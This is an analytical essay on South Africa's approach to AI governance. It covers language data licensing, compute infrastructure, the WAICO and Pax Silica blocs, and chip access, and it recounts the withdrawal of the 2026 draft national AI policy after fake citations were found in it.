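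Ministers and senior representatives of Malawi, Kenya, Nigeria, Namibia and Uganda issued a joint communique at the forum. According to IT-Online, they committed to developing shared AI infrastructure, skills training and resources, with "sovereign protection". They also called on African leaders to pool investment in shared AI projects and centres of excellence. The African Telecommunications Union was to coordinate progress reports, and follow-up work was to cover affordability targets and compute for universities, start-ups and public bodies. IT-Online does not list South Africa, the co-host, among the countries behind the communique, and it reports no budget, site or deadline. Still, five governments agreeing on a text is closer to a common African position than anything in the Gqeberha speech.

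Hover Gao, president of Huawei's sub-Saharan business, gave a keynote address at the event urging African countries to plan their AI infrastructure early. He presented China's "One Centre, Four Platforms" as a model, in which a national AI computing centre brings together computing power and data to support public services, industry, research and training. Gao argued that a similar approach would let African countries keep data within their borders. He said they should set up national or regional centres and develop models trained on African data alongside them. Much of this matches Malatsi's list. But Huawei sells equipment for such centres, and a country that took the advice might own the building and still depend on a foreign company for chips and repairs.

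Malatsi also said that Africa's heritage "is not a free input", and that anyone who trains a model on cultural expressions, traditional knowledge or community archives should do so lawfully and respectfully, and pay fairly. He thought this was both just and practical, because communities will keep contributing if they are "partners, not sources to be mined". He suggested licensing schemes, ways of sharing the benefits, and institutions to look after the material.

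This is in tension with his request at Gqeberha to share data. According to The Conversation's *AI in Africa* (2025), the Lacuna Fund has helped African researchers build over 75 open datasets, and Azime and colleagues have also published theirs. Foreign companies can use open data as easily as African start-ups can, and they have far more chips for training models on it. An African government could pay for a dataset and then pay a foreign company, by the token, to use the model that the dataset improved.

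Malatsi's licensing schemes are a partial answer. A licence could make material free for researchers and African start-ups and charge large companies. That should work for a broadcaster's archive, because somebody owns the recordings and can refuse to hand them over. With ordinary isiZulu text it is harder to know whom to pay, and a company may already have copied it from the web. Speakers of small languages also have little bargaining power, because a company that dislikes the price can leave their language out. Strict terms may therefore protect a culture but leave its speakers with worse service, and I doubt that one rule can suit every collection.

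### Whether to build computing power or rent it

Africa has 18% of the world's people but less than 1% of its data centre capacity, according to GSMA, so its capacity per person is under 6% of the world average. The Conversation gives the same share and adds that only about 5% of Africa's AI talent has enough computing power for advanced work. Both capacity figures cover data centres in general, and Africa's share of AI chips may well be smaller. Manouan, Anagbah and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Train*, note that the big cloud companies have put most of their African centres in the south of the continent, and that the latest chips there are scarce, poorly documented or perhaps absent.

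Electricity is a harder limit. Africa generates 3% of the world's power, and 600 million Africans have none at home, according to the Institute for Security Studies' *Infrastructure a must to boost Africa’s artificial intelligence sovereignty*. The paper estimates that a large language model needs tens to hundreds of megawatts. The continent needs $130 billion to $170 billion in infrastructure investment a year and currently gets $80 billion. A national AI centre would compete for that money with clinics and household connections.

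Renting computing power looks cheaper on these numbers. A government that rents pays only for the hours it uses, while its own computing centre would cost money even when idle, and the chips age quickly. Even Europe pooled its money for supercomputers, spending more than $8 billion according to The Conversation.

Manouan and colleagues reply that renting machines has its own drawbacks in Africa. Cloud companies usually bill in dollars, so the price rises when the local currency falls, and they expect payment by bank card in a region where credit card ownership averaged 4.2% in 2021. A signal from Africa to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud region and back typically takes 74 to 84 milliseconds, compared with 12 to 15 in Europe and North America. They recommend a mix of local and rented machines.

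That seems right, though the delay is a weaker reason than it looks, because it matters for live speech but hardly for training a model or for a written answer that takes seconds anyway. A local reseller that accepts mobile money could solve the payment problem without any new data centres. The better reasons to build them are to keep sensitive records under a state's own law and to reduce the risk that a foreign supplier or government cuts off access. Neither requires one centre per country, so the regional centres that both Malatsi and Gao mentioned are easier to justify than a national one on the Chinese model.

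### Whether better coverage brings a say in the rules

Even if every model worked as well in isiZulu as in English and each African region had its own cloud centre, African governments would still have the same seats in the same meetings. The Conversation sensibly treats local-language AI and participation in global standard-setting bodies as separate tasks, since ministers and diplomats can already negotiate in English or French.

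The best reply to Malatsi is that work on languages produces evidence that delegates can use to ask for something specific. An African government could propose that developers publish a model's accuracy in each language before releasing it, and cite the 16-point gap that Azime and colleagues measured. Somide already wants companies to publish token counts by language. Such rules would help speakers of small languages everywhere, so allies should be easier to find. But the evidence for the accuracy proposal already exists, so governments can make it without waiting for a new dataset or data centre.

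## Concentrated AI power, neutrality between Washington and Beijing, and the withdrawn national policy

A few American and Chinese companies own most of the leading AI models, and publishing accuracy scores would not change that. Malatsi has said little about who owns the models. At Gqeberha he mentioned "concentration of power" once, in a list of AI's possible harms, without saying whose power he meant. The sharper warning about a handful of multinationals comes from the Task Force's concept note. In 2026 the subject came up mainly when journalists asked him whether South Africa would side with the United States or China, and he said it would side with neither.

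### Companies, governments and supply chains

Power over AI can lie with companies, with governments or at a narrow point in a supply chain, and the remedies differ. If a few companies own the best models, they set the prices and terms of use, and a country can respond with competition law or by running open models itself. A government can also order companies based in its country to cut off foreign customers, even when the companies want to keep them. A second supplier in another country offers some protection against that, but it does not help if both suppliers depend on the same chip factories, and Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips.

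The government addressed these issues most fully in the Department of Communications and Digital Technologies' *Draft South Africa National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy* (2026), which Malatsi published in April and withdrew the same month. Cabinet approved the draft, so it shows the government's thinking, not only Malatsi's. In it, the department made the Competition Commission responsible for fairness in digital markets and asked for plans to reduce "hardware dependence on the US and China".

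The drafters did not settle on a position on data centres. They recommended working with foreign cloud companies and using machines abroad, partly to spare the local power supply. Directly below, they set out "a contrary view", that foreign infrastructure compromises the security of sensitive South African data and the country should therefore invest in its own. The government was admitting to a disagreement rather than adopting a policy of self-reliance. In April, TechCentral reported the warning as a candid acknowledgement of the country's exposure, but its quotation left out the words "a contrary view".

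### WAICO and Pax Silica

By the time Malatsi had to explain himself, the rivalry between Washington and Beijing had produced two international groups. The United States launched Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration on AI supply chains, in Washington on 12 December 2025. It covers chips, energy and the refining of critical minerals. TechCentral counted 24 signatories in August 2026, after a second summit in June. They included Japan, India, the United Arab Emirates, Germany, Britain and the European Union, but no African country.

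China proposed its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, as well as 12 Asian and 10 African countries. Analysts described WAICO to reporters as a home for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. South Africa is a founding member, according to SAnews' *South Africa, China deepen AI and science partnership at global summit* (2026).

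TechCentral correctly concluded that Africa is well represented in one bloc and absent from the other. But more than forty African states had joined neither, so the continent as a whole has not chosen China.

American officials treat the two memberships as incompatible. "You can't have it both ways", one of them told Reuters. The State Department also drafted a letter, since leaked, warning the 35 signatories of another American text, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity, not to join WAICO. South Africa has not signed that statement either. The threat is hard to judge because in August only Kazakhstan was known to belong to both blocs, and it had drawn American criticism but remained in both. The pressure falls on members of China's bloc, and its foreign ministry said that every country had the right to choose its partners.

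### Neutrality or non-alignment

TechCentral reported that Malatsi defended WAICO on the grounds that joining binds South Africa to nothing and that the country "is not choosing sides". He indicated that nobody had invited South Africa to join Pax Silica, and said the government would consider any invitation on its merits and through the proper diplomatic channels. He did not directly answer TechCentral's questions about which department was in charge of the matter and whether Cabinet had discussed it.

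Malatsi's claim about WAICO is somewhat too broad. A treaty that creates an organisation normally commits its members to something, if only to help run it, and Blade Nzimande, the science minister, promised in Shanghai to support making WAICO operational. The claim is easier to defend if Malatsi meant that WAICO can't dictate South Africa's AI policy. He could say the same of Pax Silica, since its text is non-binding too.

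"Neutrality" is also an odd word for a South African minister to use. Six weeks earlier, the country's foreign ministry had replied to remarks by the American ambassador with a statement titled *Non-alignment must not be conflated with neutrality* (Ministry of International Relations and Cooperation, 2026). The ministry claimed the right to cultivate relations "across the global spectrum". As the terms are usually used, a neutral state stays out of both camps, while a non-aligned state deals with either one case by case and may join what it likes.

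Malatsi describes weighing each offer on its merits, which is non-alignment rather than neutrality. A neutral South Africa should have stayed out of WAICO, but a non-aligned one was free to join and would be equally free to sign Pax Silica. Critics of his colleagues can still ask whether the government is even-handed in practice, but they can't fairly accuse it of breaking a promise of neutrality that its foreign ministry never made.

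So far South Africa leans towards China on paper, partly because only China asked. Its ministers' travel is more balanced. Malatsi visited China in July 2025 and went to California with President Ramaphosa in November 2026. South Africa's usual partners don't all take the same side either. SAIIA describes the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, as trying to move the debate on AI rules away from Western-led standards and towards digital sovereignty. Yet India has signed Pax Silica, while Brazil has joined WAICO.

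Even a completely neutral policy would address only dependence on governments. Buying from both American and Chinese companies may get South Africa a better price, but it gives the country no say in how those companies train their models.

### Who gets the chips

The hard case for Malatsi is access to advanced chips. The most capable AI chips are American designs, and the US government controls their export. It could approve sales to Pax Silica signatories quickly and make other countries wait, or it could refuse sales to WAICO members. Either policy would put South Africa at a disadvantage.

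When TechCentral put a version of this to Malatsi, he replied that "neutrality allows us to approach all considerations free from geopolitical barriers", and that the government would keep trying to preserve access to the best technology. This doesn't answer the question, because it describes how South Africa would treat the offers it receives, not which offers the Americans would make. He also cited investment by global technology companies as a sign of confidence in the current strategy. That is better evidence, but the companies may have committed the money before either bloc existed, and they can't overrule a decision on export licences.

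South Africa would have two fallbacks. It could buy Chinese hardware, since Huawei developed its own AI chips in response to American export controls and Chinese models now run on them. But as TechCentral noted in April, American and Chinese technologies are diverging, from chips to models, and switching later is expensive. A government that bought only Chinese hardware because it could get nothing else would have chosen a side without meaning to. South Africa could instead rent American chips in data centres abroad, as the national policy suggested. This would work for most research and business use, but the US government could restrict renting too, and sensitive records would leave the country.

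The case remains hypothetical, because a non-binding declaration doesn't oblige the United States to favour its signatories, and American companies want customers. But the stakes for South Africa rose in November. *President gives govt 90 days to develop AI action plan* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports that, after the California trip, Ramaphosa said the country should become "an exporter of computing services" and not merely host machines for its own market. Selling computing to others requires a steady supply of good chips, whereas a country that only wants enough computing power for its universities can get by on older or rented ones.

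### Platinum and manganese as bargaining power

South Africa's minerals and data centre market give it something to trade. It mines roughly 70% of the world's platinum and about 38% of its manganese, according to US Geological Survey figures that TechCentral cites. Adams (2026), in *South Africa Has AI Leverage. Its Draft Policy Leaves It Unused*, puts its share of the world's platinum-group reserves at about 88% and calls these metals critical to parts of the supply chains for chips and data centres. Adams adds that South Africa has Africa's largest data centre market, which gives it buying power with the big cloud companies that most African states lack.

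The criticism in that title is fair. The draft policy has a sentence on critical minerals, but it comes under energy preparedness and is about securing enough of them for South Africa. The drafters missed that other countries need these minerals from South Africa.

It is less clear how much the minerals would help South Africa in a negotiation over chips. Carmakers are the biggest buyers of platinum, which they use in catalytic converters, and most manganese goes into steel. Holding back exports would hurt car factories and steelworks around the world, many of them in China, well before it hurt an American chip designer. South Africa would also lose the income, and mining companies would lay people off, so the threat is not very believable.

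South Africa's minerals are more useful as an offer than as a threat. The State Department said in March 2026 that it intended, with Congress, to put $250 million into a fund for extracting and processing critical minerals. South Africa could offer a long-term supply contract or a site for a refinery and ask for predictable chip licences in return. The two governments could make this deal without South Africa joining Pax Silica. Malatsi couldn't make the deal alone, because another minister is responsible for mining, and nothing he told TechCentral suggests that he has proposed it.

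Before President Ramaphosa's trip to California, Tlhabi (2026) wrote in *Beyond photo ops* that a president travelling with eight ministers owed the public an explanation of what the country expected to gain. Tlhabi wanted deals that protected sovereignty, jobs and data. Ramaphosa, who travelled with a delegation of about 300, returned promising a plan.

### How the national policy fell apart

While Malatsi was arguing that Africa should help write global AI rules, South Africa was already drafting its own. The department had published a framework in August 2024 and received 32 submissions on it. Cabinet approved the resulting 86-page draft on 25 March 2026, and Malatsi published it on 10 April, with two months for public comment. The government had planned to finalise the policy in the 2025/26 financial year, which ended ten days before the draft was published. TechCentral reported that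 Malatsi told the television channel Newzroom Afrika that week, "We are a little late".

The draft proposed seven new bodies, including a National AI Commission, a regulator, an ombudsperson and an insurance fund for people harmed by AI where nobody could establish who was liable. Its goals were for South Africa to lead the continent in AI and to influence "global AI ethics and governance frameworks". The technology investor Stafford Masie, an early critic, warned in an open letter that the plan put governance ahead of infrastructure and risked "regulating away" the country's place in the AI economy.

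That debate had barely started when the news site News24 found that the reference list contained articles that did not exist. According to TechCentral, at least six of the 67 entries were false. Some cited nonexistent journals, and others cited articles that real journals had never published, as the editors of three journals confirmed.

Malatsi withdrew the draft on 26 April, sixteen days after publishing it. In his statement, which Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026) reproduces in full, he wrote, "This failure is not a mere technical issue". He thought the most likely explanation was that someone had included AI-generated citations without checking them. He promised "consequence management" for those responsible for drafting and quality assurance, and officials were later suspended.

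Politicians disagree about whether Malatsi took enough of the blame himself. Khusela Diko, the ANC chair of Parliament's communications committee, accused him of looking for a "scape-bot", while Dean Macpherson, a fellow DA minister, defended him. According to Schutters, Malatsi told the GovTech audience in September that his side had been "very, very robust" in its feedback from the first draft. But in the account Whitehead published days later, he said "we didn't interrogate the bibliography". Saying "we" was an improvement on April, when he had blamed the department. Few ministers read footnotes, though, and the draft also went through a cluster of ministries and the full Cabinet, where nobody caught the false references either.

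The replacement has slipped more than once:

- On 12 May, Malatsi announced an independent panel to rebuild the policy, with no date for a new draft. Benjamin Rosman, an AI researcher at Wits University, chairs it, and the members include Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria and Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa.
- Later that month the target was January 2027, according to Reuters' *South Africa targets January 2027 for revised AI policy after earlier withdrawal* (2026).
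- In September, Malatsi moved it to March 2027.
- In October, van Rooyen (2026), in *South Africa's AI policy team is racing a 30 November deadline*, reported that March was the date for reaching Cabinet and that public comment would come only afterwards.
- In November, officials working on the redraft told MPs that they had no mandate to brief them, according to TechCentral's *Officials leave MPs in the dark on South Africa's AI policy* (2026). The committee was meanwhile considering a proposal for a dedicated AI Act.

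The department still says it aims to finalise the policy in the 2026/27 financial year, Mzekandaba reported in November. That year ends on 31 March. If public comment starts after Cabinet has seen the text, the department will have at most a second draft by then, so it can't meet the target.

Ramaphosa's action plan may well overtake the missing national policy. In late November he gave his government 90 days, until late February, to write the plan, which a small team led by the Presidency is to carry out. Its four priorities are better public services, investment in AI infrastructure, local skills and technology, and preparation for AI's risks, including "appropriate regulatory safeguards". Mzekandaba noted that nobody has explained how the plan fits with the missing policy. The last priority overlaps with what Malatsi's panel is supposed to settle, and a plan with the president's backing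 and firm deadlines could leave the panel to fill in details.

### Whether a country without a policy can argue for rules

A government that has failed to write its own AI rules looks like a poor advocate for letting Africa help write global ones. The problems with the withdrawn policy's bibliography are embarrassing, but they do not affect the merits of Malatsi's arguments about language and exclusion. They do more damage to the claim that African institutions have the expertise to take part, because drafting the policy was a test of that expertise at home and the department failed it.

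Without a national policy that sets out what their country wants, negotiators also have to improvise or stick to general principles on questions such as who pays when an AI system causes harm. Other African governments are better placed. Six already had AI strategies in 2024, and DLA Piper's *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) names another, Zambia, as a country with a national policy. South Africa isn't the natural choice if the continent wants a spokesperson who can point to working rules.

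Malatsi hasn't answered this objection directly. He came closest in the withdrawal statement, where he said the lapse "proves why vigilant human oversight" of AI is critical, and called it a lesson taken "with humility". That response has some merit, because his department's mistake was the kind regulators everywhere worry about, and he publicly withdrew the draft within weeks instead of quietly correcting the list. But the mistake only shows why AI needs rules, which doesn't give anyone a reason to let South Africa help write them.

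A better reply is that South Africa has more in place than the headlines suggest. Fasken, a law firm, points out that the 2024 framework still stands and will probably shape the next draft, and that the data protection law already applies to AI tools. South African negotiators could base positions on both. The United States has great influence over AI governance without a comprehensive federal AI law, but that influence rests on American companies and chips, so the comparison helps Malatsi less than it seems to. A country without them depends much more on the quality of its proposals.

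The UN's dialogue on AI governance meets in New York in May 2027. If Cabinet approves the redraft at the end of March and allows 60 days for comment, as it did last time, South Africa's delegates will arrive with a draft policy that is still open for public comment.
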